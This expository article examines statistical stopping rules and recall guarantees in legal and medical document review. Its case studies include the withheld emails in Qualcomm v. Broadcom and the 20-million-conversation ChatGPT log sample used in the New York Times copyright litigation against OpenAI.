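Fixing r and j beforehand also avoids the common mistake of estimating recall after every batch and stopping the first time the estimate passes the target. Reviewers who do this tend to stop when the sample overestimates recall. In a simple example from Lewis and colleagues, a reviewer with a 50% target and ten sample documents stops at an average true recall of about 45%. Repeating an elusion test until a sample contains no relevant documents has the same flaw. If a bad review has a 5% chance of passing each test and nobody improves it, it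 has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

### Tests on 555 topics

Cormack and Grossman tested their method on 555 topics from eight collections, with 4.5 million documents in all. The collections included the emails of two American governors, hacker forums, intensive-care records and news stories. In seven of the eight collections, between 96% and 100% of the reviews reached 70% recall.

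In the eighth collection, which came from earlier trials of search engines, only 89% of reviews reached 70% recall. The paper doesn't explain this figure, which is hard to reconcile with another it reports. If 11% of reviews had fallen short of 70%, the root-mean-square gap between actual and perfect recall would be more than 9 percentage points, but the reported gap is 8.7. Some topics in that collection had only four relevant documents, fewer than the ten the method needs to hide, so a misprint or a quirk in the simulation is a more likely cause than a failure of the guarantee.

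Bron and colleagues later retested the method in 2,820 simulated reviews. It reached 70% recall in 97% of them (the formula predicts at least 97%), 80% recall in 90% (at least 89%), 90% recall in 69% (at least 65%) and 95% recall in 48% (at least 40%). The guarantee therefore held at all four levels, but it does not extend to complete recall. Only 19% of the reviews that stopped at the tenth hidden document had found everything.

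The main problem with Cormack and Grossman's method was the amount of reading it required. In the search-engine collection, topics had between 4 and 161 relevant documents among 528,256, and people had to read about 170,000 documents per topic, almost a third of the collection. As the number of relevant documents falls, the number people must read approaches the whole collection, because almost all of the reading goes into finding ten relevant documents to hide.

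The study compared the hidden-sample method with two rules that have no guarantee. The "knee" rule stops the search when relevant documents suddenly become scarce, meaning that the rate of finding them has dropped to a sixth of what it was, or lower still if the search has found few so far. In the search-engine collection, it required reading about 7,600 documents per topic and always reached 70% recall. Under the "budget" rule, people read roughly as many documents as the hidden-sample method would require, but take them all from the top of the software's ranking. Average recall across the eight collections was between 94% and 100% with this rule, compared with 88% to 94% for the hidden-sample method, which uses some of the reading time to certify recall rather than to find more documents.

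The knee rule did less well in the later tests. In 66% of Bron and colleagues' runs, it never triggered a stop, so the reviewers read everything. The researchers suspect this is because many of their collections had fewer than 100 relevant documents.

### What a certificate means for five decisive documents

Suppose a collection of a million documents has 10,000 relevant ones, and five of those are decisive. The lawyers read about 29,900 random documents, hide the 299 relevant ones from the search, and wait until it has found them all. They can now certify 99% recall. But 99% recall allows 100 misses, and all five decisive documents could be among them. The hidden set has only about a 14% chance of containing any of the five.

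The certified recall would apply to the decisive documents only if the search found them as easily as the rest. Blair and Maron's lawsuit gives good reason not to assume this, because some people involved called the accident an "unfortunate situation," which a search for "accident" could miss.

To certify anything about the decisive documents as a class, the lawyers would have to hide decisive documents. Certifying even 80% recall takes 14, and only five exist. The formula overstates the number needed for such a small class, but even if the lawyers knew there were only five, an exact calculation shows that they would have to hide four to be 95% sure that the search finds at least four of the five. To find those four, they would have to read an average of two-thirds of the collection at random, which would leave them little need for the search.

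A cleverer procedure cannot rescue them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, consider any check that always gives the all-clear when a discard pile contains nothing relevant, and wrongly gives it at most 5% of the time when the pile contains m or more relevant documents. They prove that if the pile has N documents and none is relevant, the check must on average read at least

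0.95 × N / m

of them. The checker may choose each document in light of the previous ones, and may also read everything that the search selected.

Their proof compares a clean pile with one that has m relevant documents planted at random. A checker who reads T documents misses all the planted ones with probability at least 1 − mT/N. The checker has then seen exactly what they would have seen in the clean pile, so they must give the same answer. They can make this unlikely only by reading more documents.

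The result also holds if "relevant" means "decisive". Ruling out a single decisive document requires reading 95% of the pile, the same as with a plain random sample. Ruling out five or more requires reading at least 19% of the pile in theory, and 45% with a plain random sample. A better method can reduce the reading by a factor of about three at most. Reducing it further requires an assumption about where the missed documents are.

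### Estimating how many documents remain

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals, marking them, releasing them and setting the traps again. If most of the later catch already has marks, few animals remain unseen. Bron and colleagues applied this idea to documents, using a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. Their "trappers" were four machine-learning programs and a fifth program that picked documents at random, each with its own list of finds. If f₁ is the number of relevant documents that exactly one program has found, and f₂ the number that exactly two have found, then

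estimated number still missing = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In one example, 120 of 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 decisions, the programs had found 92 of them, with 40 on exactly one list and 33 on exactly two. The formula gives an estimate of 24 still missing and 116 in total, with a 95% range of 103 to 145 for the total.

This method needs no hidden sample, but it assumes that the programs search independently and that the number of programs that find a document follows a particular statistical pattern. If some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives only a lower bound. All four machine-learning programs also worked from the same counts of at most 3,000 common words. A decisive email in unusual language could be hard for all of them to find, and a document that no program finds is not counted in f₁ or f₂.

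AutoStop, which Dan Li and Evangelos Kanoulas published in 2020, takes its sample from the search itself. As Bron and colleagues describe it, the program picks documents at random but gives those near the top of its ranking a better chance. It corrects for this by weighting each relevant document it picks according to that document's chance of selection, so one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. The resulting estimate of the total number of relevant documents is right on average, even if the ranking is poor. But a relevant document near the bottom will almost never be picked, so when only a few such documents exist, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

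Yang and colleagues warn that methods of this kind make the search less efficient. In Bron and colleagues' simulations, reviews that stopped as soon as they reached 95% recall had covered 22% of the documents with ordinary ranking, 33% with the five programs and 51% with AutoStop.

In simulations, stopping decisions were less reliable than the statistics suggest. Bron and colleagues tested cautious versions of AutoStop and the Chao method, which stopped only when the upper end of a 95% range for the number of relevant documents implied 95% recall. AutoStop reached that target in 89% of runs, after people had read 74% of the documents. The Chao method reached it in 70% of runs, after people had read 40% of them. The simulations checked whether to stop after every ten documents, and this repeated testing probably explains part of the shortfall. They also excluded collections with fewer than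 ten relevant documents, so the results provide no evidence about searches where only a handful exist.

A model trained on old reviews can also determine when to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes a single model that works for several recall targets and performed well on six benchmark datasets. Its reliability depends on new reviews resembling the old ones.

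### Replacing the pass mark

Cormack and Grossman were dissatisfied with the pass mark in their own guarantee. A review with 69% recall fails while one with 70% passes, and a review that finds everything is rated no higher than one that finds 70%. The pass mark also doesn't account for how important the missed documents are.

They would rather use a loss function, an idea they took from the quality engineer Genichi Taguchi:

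loss = (1 − recall)²

Recall of 90% gives a loss of 0.01, 70% gives 0.09 and 40% gives 0.36, so large failures count much more than small ones. Important documents can have their own category, with recall calculated separately for each category and the losses averaged. Suppose a search finds 95% of 995 ordinary relevant documents and none of five decisive ones. Its overall recall is 94.5%, which passes comfortably. With two equally weighted categories, its loss is about 0.5, the same as finding only 29% of all relevant documents when they are scored as a single category.

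They also treated wasted reading as a loss. On that basis, they judged the knee rule the best compromise and wrote that their provably reliable method generally gave worse results than the other two.

A loss function is a better way to compare search methods, but it can't replace a certificate in a live review, because calculating the loss for decisive documents requires knowing how many the search missed. Cormack and Grossman could make a similar calculation only because people had already graded the documents in their test collections. On 84 topics with a "highly relevant" grade, the hidden-sample and knee rules missed a smaller share of the highly relevant documents than of the others. Cormack and Grossman call this a small experiment that supports no firm conclusions.

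### Stopping when the decision is clear

Some recent work gives up recall as the goal. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) objects that recall measures the share of relevant documents found, when what matters is whether they answer the question. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, have the reader continue only while

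chance that the next document matters × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

One of Fletcher and Stevenson's tests involves a critical item in the strict sense. Someone is deciding whether to file a patent application, and a single earlier document that describes the invention is enough to defeat it. The test used 1,000 applications, half of which had such a document in the collection. In the version that demanded the strongest evidence before abandoning an application, people read an average of 3.4 documents and made the right decision 89.1% of the time. With the quantile rule, they read 2,148 and were always right. Fletcher and Stevenson score the short search higher because they count the extra reading as a greater loss than the mistakes it prevented.

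In this version, a reader who finds nothing always advises filing, so every mistake involved an application that had a fatal document. The short search therefore missed the fatal document in about 22% of the cases where one existed. That miss rate was acceptable because making the right decision instead of the wrong one was valued at the effort of reading 200 documents. A lawyer whose case depends on one email would value the right decision far more, and the same formula would then recommend reading many more documents.

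The formula also needs a good estimate of the chance that the next document is the decisive one. Fletcher and Stevenson derived theirs from 500 other applications whose decisive documents were already known. Few organisations have that many past examples of the critical item they are looking for.

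## Qualcomm v. Broadcom and the experiments on whether missed documents matter

These tests and stopping rules cover only the files that somebody has collected. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, an American patent case that went to trial in January 2007, Qualcomm gave Broadcom 1.2 million pages of documents but withheld more than 46,000 documents that contradicted its main argument. Qualcomm had never searched the laptop where the first of them turned up.

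Magistrate Judge Barbara Major of the US District Court for the Southern District of California investigated the failure twice. Her findings are in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008) and the *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010).

### Twenty-one emails on a laptop

Qualcomm sued Broadcom, a rival chipmaker, in October 2005, claiming that Broadcom infringed two Qualcomm patents by making products that used H.264, a standard for compressing video. The Joint Video Team (JVT) had published the standard in May 2003. Companies that helped write it had to identify any patents that might be essential to it and license them free of charge or on reasonable terms. If Qualcomm had taken part in 2002 or early 2003, it could not sue companies for using the standard.

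Qualcomm said that it first attended a JVT meeting in December 2003. Broadcom asked for every document about Qualcomm's participation, and Qualcomm agreed to hand over what a reasonable search could find. Two employees testified as the company's most knowledgeable witnesses on the subject, and both wrongly denied that Qualcomm had been involved while the JVT was writing the standard. Qualcomm had not searched either witness's computer. Broadcom had one document suggesting earlier involvement, a JVT report from December 2002. It listed the members of a mailing list called "avc_ce", including Viji Raveendran, a Qualcomm engineer.

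While preparing Raveendran to testify, a junior lawyer named Adam Bier found an email from August 2002 welcoming her to that list. On 14 January 2007, five days after the trial began, the two of them searched her laptop for "avc_ce" and found 21 emails from November 2002 that discussed the standard. Qualcomm's lawyers decided that Broadcom had not asked for such emails, so they withheld them. Four days later, one of the lawyers told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent an email to the list.

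On 24 January, Broadcom's lawyer asked Raveendran in cross-examination whether she had received emails from the list, and she admitted that she had. Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails during the lunch break.

Even then, Qualcomm insisted its search had been reasonable. In March it agreed to search the email of five trial witnesses for "JVT", "avc_ce" and "H.264", and in April it admitted it had found thousands of relevant documents. By the end of June it had searched the email archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents, totaling over 300,000 pages.

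### What the courts decided

The jury still sided with Broadcom. According to the Federal Circuit's *Qualcomm v Broadcom* (2008), it found that Broadcom had not infringed either patent and advised that Qualcomm had lost the right to enforce them. In August 2007 the trial judge, Rudi Brewster, declared both patents unenforceable. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Blasts Qualcomm Patents* (2008), the appeal court upheld the misconduct findings in December 2008 but limited the penalty to products that used H.264.

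In January 2008 Major found that Qualcomm had intentionally withheld the documents. She ordered it to pay Broadcom's legal costs of about $8.6 million, less anything it paid under Brewster's earlier award, and referred six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers to the State Bar of California. Major inferred that Qualcomm might never have sued if it had intended to disclose the emails. The emails were critical items in that sense, even though Broadcom won without most of them.

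Two months later, Brewster set aside the sanctions against the six lawyers because Qualcomm's claim of attorney-client privilege had kept them from defending themselves. After fifteen months of new evidence, Major decided in 2010 not to punish them. She still considered it undisputed that Qualcomm had improperly withheld the documents, but she found no bad faith by the lawyers and blamed "an incredible breakdown in communication".

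Her second investigation also established why nobody had searched the witnesses' computers. Kevin Leung, the outside lawyer who signed Qualcomm's answers to Broadcom, had asked for the witnesses' files. Qualcomm's paralegals told him he didn't need them because they probably duplicated material in company databases that the paralegals were already searching. Leung and a colleague accepted this without looking at any of the witnesses' files or knowing what the databases contained. Nobody objected when Leung then told the trial team that anything relevant on those computers "would be cumulative of documents otherwise collected and produced".

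The lawyers had also asked people, but the answers were no more help. By the lawyers' count, fifteen Qualcomm employees assured them on 31 occasions that the company had not taken part in the JVT, or probably had not. Five outsiders, including the JVT's chair, believed the same. Raveendran testified that she did not know whether a Qualcomm consultant had attended JVT meetings, although she had exchanged about 118 emails with the consultant who did.

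### Which checks could have exposed the gap

Neither of Major's orders mentions a statistical test of Qualcomm's search. Most of the tests that lawyers now use would not have helped.

| Check | What it covers | Could it have exposed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion test | Collected files that the review set aside | No |
| *Broiler Chicken* test | Collected files that matched the search terms | No |
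| Grossman and Cormack's extra sample | Collected files that the search terms excluded | Only if Qualcomm had collected the missing email |
| Random sample of the 21 employees' email | Everything in their archives | Almost certainly |
| Comparing the list of witnesses with the list of computers searched | Qualcomm's own search records | Yes |
| Searching Raveendran's laptop for "avc_ce" | One laptop | Yes, and it did |

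A sample from the right archives would have worked because so many documents were missing. A random sample of 3,000 emails would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 46,000 missing documents even if the archives had held 46 million emails, more than two million per employee. But if Raveendran's 21 emails had been the only missing documents, and the archives had held a million emails, the chance would have been about 6%.

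Sampling also depends on reviewers recognising relevant documents when they see them. Qualcomm's trial team decided that Broadcom had not requested the 21 emails. If the same lawyers had checked a random sample, they could have drawn several of those emails and still reported finding nothing relevant.

The easiest checks needed no sampling. Qualcomm kept detailed records of whose computers it had searched and with which terms, so anyone who compared them with the list of witnesses would have seen that some witnesses' computers had not been searched. Qualcomm also found JVT documents from after September 2003 but none from before, which Brewster called inexplicable. Major noted that nobody had checked travel records to see which employees had gone to the cities where the JVT met. Each of these checks uses one set of records to look for gaps in another, and a random sample of the collected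 files cannot do that. An AI company has the same problem if some of its transcripts never reach the database it searches.

### The argument that missed documents repeat the found ones

The paralegals were badly wrong to assume that the unsearched files would add nothing new, but the assumption is often reasonable. The search researcher Herbert Roitblat argues that lawyers want information, and that the same information often appears in many documents. A search can therefore miss 20% of the relevant documents without missing any of the relevant facts.

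*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) compares this with collecting cards from packets of bubblegum. A child can complete the set without buying every packet in the shop, and how long it takes depends mostly on the rarest card. Lawyers don't know how many topics their documents cover or how rare each one is, but they know how many relevant documents they found and have an estimate of recall.

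His calculation starts with the zero-finding bound. Suppose a search found n₁ relevant documents and missed n₂. If a topic does not appear in any of the found documents, its highest plausible prevalence p among relevant documents is about 3 divided by n₁. The chance that a topic this common appears at least once among the missed documents is 1 − (1 − p)^n₂. Roitblat multiplies this by the 5% chance that the topic escaped the found documents:

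chance of a new topic among the missed documents = 0.05 × [1 − (1 − p)^n₂]

If a search with 80% recall found 100,000 relevant documents, it missed 25,000. The bound p is then about 1 in 33,000. A topic that common has a 53% chance of appearing among the missed documents, which makes the final figure 2.6%. At 50% recall, the final figure is still only 4.75%. The number of documents doesn't affect these percentages, because at a given recall the missed set grows in proportion to the found set.

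Roitblat tested the idea on two collections. The first, described most fully in *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020), combined 1,676 social media messages that other researchers had classified as microaggressions with 2,000 other texts. Software sorted the microaggressions into 100 topics by the words they used. A separate program, trained without the topics, then found 81% of the microaggressions. It missed 318, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. Another program, which used continuous active learning to re-rank unread documents after each batch of decisions, also reached 81% recall and covered every topic.

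The second collection was much larger, with almost 12 million web pages that a commercial system had labelled with 64 categories. Roitblat treated every page as relevant and counted how many someone would have to read to see each category at least once. In the order the company had received them, it took 931,226 pages, or about 8%. He then shuffled the pages 2,000 times. The first 6.7% of the pages covered all the categories in half of the shuffles, and the first 18.4% did in 95% of them, though the worst shuffle took 43%.

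He concludes that even fairly low recall can be enough. As further support, he cites his own 2010 study, in which two teams of reviewers each found about half the relevant documents but agreed on only 28% of the documents that either had selected. He writes that both teams had presumably found much the same information in different documents.

Roitblat also cites the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who were satisfied with searches that had 20% recall. This is much weaker evidence, because those lawyers believed recall was far higher.

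### A fact that only one document records

Redundancy gives very good protection to a fact that appears in several documents, as long as the search misses documents at random. If K documents record the fact, then

chance of missing all of them ≈ (1 − recall)^K

At 80% recall, a search has a 4% chance of missing both documents when two record a fact, and a 0.03% chance of missing all five when five do. But if only one email records the fact, the search has a 20% chance of missing it.

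Roitblat's figure of 2.6% looks much more reassuring because it is for a topic that would appear, on average, about three times among the found documents. He treats the figure as a maximum, but his formula gives higher chances for rarer topics. The table below shows the formula's highest value at each level of recall, alongside the chance of missing a fact that exactly one document records.

| Recall | Roitblat's figure | Highest value for any single topic | Fact recorded in exactly one document |
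|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6% | 8% | 20% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 13% | 30% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 19% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.75% | 25% | 50% |

The third column is lower than the fourth because it allows for the possibility that no document mentions the topic. Each figure in the table applies to a single topic. If a case involves ten facts that each appear in only one document, a search with 80% recall has an 89% chance of missing at least one of them.

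Neither experiment tested facts this rare. In *FOMO* (2021), Roitblat reports that the rarest topic among the microaggressions made up 0.24% of the messages, or about four. At 81% recall, the chance of missing all four at random is about 1 in 800. His 2022 paper gives 0.1%, or about two messages, which would make the chance nearly 4%. The rarest web category appeared on about 17 pages. Missing a topic in either test would have taken very bad luck, or a biased search.

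The topics were also too broad to represent a decisive fact. In the first experiment, software defined them by grouping words that tended to occur together. Roitblat compares the web categories to the issue labels that lawyers put on documents. A found document could count as covering the topic "JVT meetings" without showing that Qualcomm attended one in 2002. The initial program in the first experiment also learned from a random three-quarters of the microaggressions, an advantage that no lawyer has at the start of a search.

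Lawyers and judges often ask Roitblat whether a missed document might prove a point better than the ones already found. He replies that they can treat the better evidence as a separate topic with its own prevalence, and that nothing about strong evidence should make it systematically harder to find. Treating it as a separate topic is sensible, but that topic may contain only one document, in which case the last column of the table applies. His second claim is doubtful when the people who wrote the documents had something to hide. Roitblat mentions a case in which "chocolates" meant bribes. His point is that reviewers can overlook the importance of a document they have already found, which his calculation does not cover, but the same code word could also cause a search for "bribe" to miss the document.

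He adds that if decisive documents are harder to identify, further searching is likely to miss them too. That is a reason not to spend more on the same kind of search, but it does not give the other side any more assurance that the documents don't exist.

The Qualcomm case exposes a different weakness, which is that redundancy doesn't help when all the copies are in places nobody searches. Many documents recorded the company's participation, and if Qualcomm had found even 1% of the 46,000 at random, it would have had about 460. But its misses weren't random, because it had not searched the email archives that held the documents or used the obvious search terms. Roitblat acknowledges that a biased search could neglect some topics, and that his method does not help lawyers decide whose files to search.

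Roitblat's argument does help a judge decide whether to order more work. Courts require only a reasonable search, and a party that has already produced 100,000 relevant documents will mostly find repetition in the next 25,000. He compares further searching to paying for a chance to look for a lottery ticket that might be worth nothing or might be worth the whole case. The comparison is fair, but it makes the decision depend on how much the case is worth and how likely one document is to settle it, and recall measures neither of these.

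### Does high recall cover every subtopic?

In *Multi-Faceted Recall* (2015), Cormack and Grossman examined a related problem, that a search can have high overall recall and still miss an entire subtopic. It could reach 80% recall, for example, by finding nearly everything about four subtopics and nothing about a fifth of equal size. They simulated reviews that used continuous active learning and calculated recall separately for each subtopic, or facet. According to the summary in *QuOTeS* (2023), a paper about software for summarising technical documents, the method efficiently reached high recall on every facet. Cormack and Grossman concluded that a review may achieve high overall recall without sacrificing identifiable categories of relevant information.

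A plausible reason is that once the software has found most of the documents on one subtopic, few good candidates remain there, so relevant documents on other subtopics rise in its ranking. The result is good evidence against the fear that such software will miss a whole department's pricing reports while it keeps collecting copies of something easier to find.

But a subtopic needs a fair number of documents before its recall means much. For a subtopic with one document, recall is either zero or 100%, and an average over many such subtopics would be the chance of finding a single document. The software learns from documents that reviewers have marked relevant, so if only one document uses a particular vocabulary, the software has no earlier example to learn it from.

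### Missed studies in medical reviews

Medical researchers can measure directly how much missed documents change a conclusion. They often use meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, and they are usually expected to find every relevant study first. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (Norman, Leeflang and colleagues, 2019) examined what would happen if researchers stopped looking early.

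Norman and colleagues used 48 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough medical reviews, each examining how accurately a medical test detects a disease. The two main results were sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Software ranked the candidate articles, and the simulation recalculated both results each time it reached another relevant study. The researchers treated the estimate from all the relevant studies as the truth and measured how far the early estimate was from it.

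In one simulation, the search stopped once the estimates had settled to within about one percentage point, it had found 15 relevant studies, or fewer than one in 1,000 of the articles being read was relevant. For the largest meta-analysis in each review, the search found 70% of the relevant studies on average, and the error averaged 1.3 percentage points. Norman and colleagues had previously found discrepancies of about 2 points just from recalculating the reviews' published results. People had to read at most 2,308 articles per review, compared with as many as 43,363 in a full search.

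This is the best evidence that missing documents can be harmless, since it measures the effect on the final answer. At 95% recall, the average error was only 0.1 points. But even with a cautious stopping rule, the error for an individual meta-analysis could reach 8 points.

The number of studies found mattered more than the percentage found. In meta-analyses with at least 20 studies, the last study found changed the result by at most 2 points. The change was up to 4 points with at least ten studies and up to 16 with at least five. With only three studies, the estimates were accurate only to within roughly 50% of their final values.

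The experiment left out the meta-analyses with the least redundancy. Norman and colleagues included only 400 of the 1,354 in the combined dataset, those with at least three studies in PubMed, a large database of medical research. Only 96 of the 400 had ten or more. If a meta-analysis were based on one study, missing that study would remove the whole result.

Norman and colleagues also cite research on shortened literature searches that supports the same conclusion. In one study, a shortened search changed the conclusions of 36% of randomly chosen reviews, but only 11% of reviews that included at least ten studies. The most common change was that reviewers became less confident in their conclusion.

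Reviews in which a language model selects the articles have given similar results. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* recalculated the pooled results of five reviews and found that the articles the model had missed did not substantially affect the conclusions.

The redundancy argument suits medical reviews because their answer is an average, and one study among 20 usually has only a modest influence on it. But a patent case can depend on whether a company attended a meeting, and one email can prove that it did. An average is also reliable only if the missed studies don't bias it. Norman and colleagues found that their ranking software distorted the results no more than reading the articles in random order, but a search that left out the email of every important witness would bias the evidence.

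### Why a missed document usually stays missing

It is hard to find a public case in which a review passed a statistical test and was later shown to have missed a decisive document. *Qualcomm* is not one, because the orders describe no such test. Roitblat writes that many lawyers have stories about finding something critical only after searching further, but that anecdotes are not data. He is right that these stories don't show how often reviews miss critical documents, but the lack of public cases doesn't show that such misses are rare, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice them.

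The party that holds the discard pile has no reason to keep reading after a court or an opponent has accepted its search. If it later finds a damaging email, it may be tempted to decide, as Qualcomm's lawyers did, that nobody had asked for it. The opponent cannot look in the pile, so it cannot tell a missed document from one that never existed. A good test result makes missed documents even less likely to be found, since it gives the judge a reason to refuse further searches.

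The Qualcomm documents came to light through a series of accidents. Broadcom happened to have an old mailing list with one Qualcomm address on it. The case went to trial, which most lawsuits do not, and Qualcomm called the engineer at that address as a witness. Her lawyer found the emails while preparing her to testify. Patch, the lawyer who questioned her for Qualcomm, asked only whether she remembered reading any emails from the list. Broadcom learned of them because its lawyer asked whether she had received any. Even then, Qualcomm searched further only when Broadcom threatened to return to court.

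Broadcom could not easily have sought a court order for disclosure earlier, because a party normally asks for one when its opponent refuses to hand something over, and Qualcomm had agreed to hand everything over. Major made this point in a footnote, asking "What would the court have compelled" except what Qualcomm had already promised to do.

Norman and colleagues could measure the effect of missed studies because they had the complete set of relevant studies. To measure the effect of missed documents in a lawsuit, someone who knew the case well enough to recognise a decisive document would have to read everything the review had discarded after it passed its test. That would cost far more than the search itself, and only the party that would be harmed by the findings could do it.

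## The New York Times v. OpenAI: 20 million chat logs as a sample

In most lawsuits, a company searches its own records and its opponent sees only what the search found. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, judges ordered the company to hand over an entire sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, although almost none of them were related to newspapers. Both sides have since used the sample to argue about how often ChatGPT repeats articles.

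The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein's court in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has handled the disputes over evidence. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT repeats passages from them to users, which both sides call "regurgitation". The chat logs matter most for the regurgitation claim.

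### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chat logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In an objection filed on 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old logs, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every conversation that mentioned the Times, it would have to decompress them all. The two sides therefore agreed to decompress a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

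In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked Wang to order 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. In August they picked nearly that many from a metadata list OpenAI had given them. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025).

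OpenAI had argued for a smaller sample by citing *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case brought by music publishers. The judge there had used Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size, and the sample was 5 million records.

In July the news publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, as OpenAI (2025) reminded Wang in a letter. The table uses the lower figure, and its last column assumes a total of 20 billion logs.

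| Sample size | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error on the rate | Chance of including one particular conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | ±28% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% | 1 in 14 |

Twenty million chat logs is a sensible sample size for measuring how often something happens, including something this rare. But even the sample the publishers first proposed would probably have missed any particular conversation.

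### Who gets to search the sample

OpenAI spent about two and a half months decompressing the conversations and removing identifying details. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI wanted to run the search itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, and OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to hand over everything.

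OpenAI argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. In its updated objection of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding these with search terms and by matching strings of words from the articles. For everything else, it suggested, the publishers could use statistics about the conversations without reading them.

OpenAI argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. Such records may also still be traceable to individuals. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was. OpenAI added that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over only 82,150 of its own staff's chat logs, which was all there were.

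The publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2025), told Wang that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext". They had agreed to fairly strict protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, only the Times' lawyers and expert analysts could see the data.

Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to give the publishers the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing confidentiality order were inadequate, and that the *Concord* judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over all 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to hand them over. On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else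 people used ChatGPT for.

Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on a ruling that protected wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

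There is also a statistical reason for the publishers to have the whole sample. They would need all 20 million conversations to check what OpenAI's search had missed, which their experts could do by running their own searches on the same records and comparing the results.

De-identification can make those searches worse, though. On 15 December OpenAI delivered a version with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI replaced it on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say the new version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which are obvious search terms.

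### What each side can prove with it

If there are 20 billion logs, the sample contains one in every thousand. The table shows what that means for an output, depending on how many times ChatGPT produced it.

| Times the output occurred in 20 billion logs | Expected in the sample | Chance that the sample includes it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
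| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

An output that occurred 10,000 times should appear about ten times in the sample, which is enough to estimate its frequency roughly. A single decisive exchange, such as a user explaining that they had cancelled a subscription because ChatGPT gave them the articles, would have a one in a thousand chance of being included.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the sample, or 0.00012%, about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, including 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News newspapers together. The longest passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words.

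These rates cannot all have the same denominator. The brief gives 0.000002% for The Intercept, which would be 0.4 of a conversation out of 20 million. That expert presumably divided by something larger, perhaps the number of individual replies.

The sample supports OpenAI's claim that verbatim copying is rare in the chats it covers. If the true rate were twice as high, the sample would be very unlikely to contain as few as 24 instances. But a rate of 24 in 20 million would mean about 24,000 instances in 20 billion conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 15,000 to 36,000, which the publishers can reasonably call a lot of copying. The two sides disagree less about how often copying occurs than about whether to judge it as a share of conversations or as a total.

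The publishers and OpenAI also disagree about what to count, and a sample can't settle which kind of output should matter legally. The publishers' estimate of 200 to 1,200 was for conversations with relevant output of any kind, whereas OpenAI's 24 includes only word-for-word repetition.

The sample also shows little about which articles ChatGPT has repeated. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Twenty-four instances can identify only a handful of those works. If an article never appears in the sample, the zero-finding bound still allows for up to about 3,000 appearances in 20 billion logs.

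For a particular article, trying to make the model reproduce it is more informative. OpenAI's expert did this with 710 randomly chosen works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the zero-finding bound, that kind of prompt would work on at most about 0.4% of the articles. Experts for the Times, the Daily News newspapers and Ziff Davis tried much harder, using over 250 million prompts, non-public models, and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

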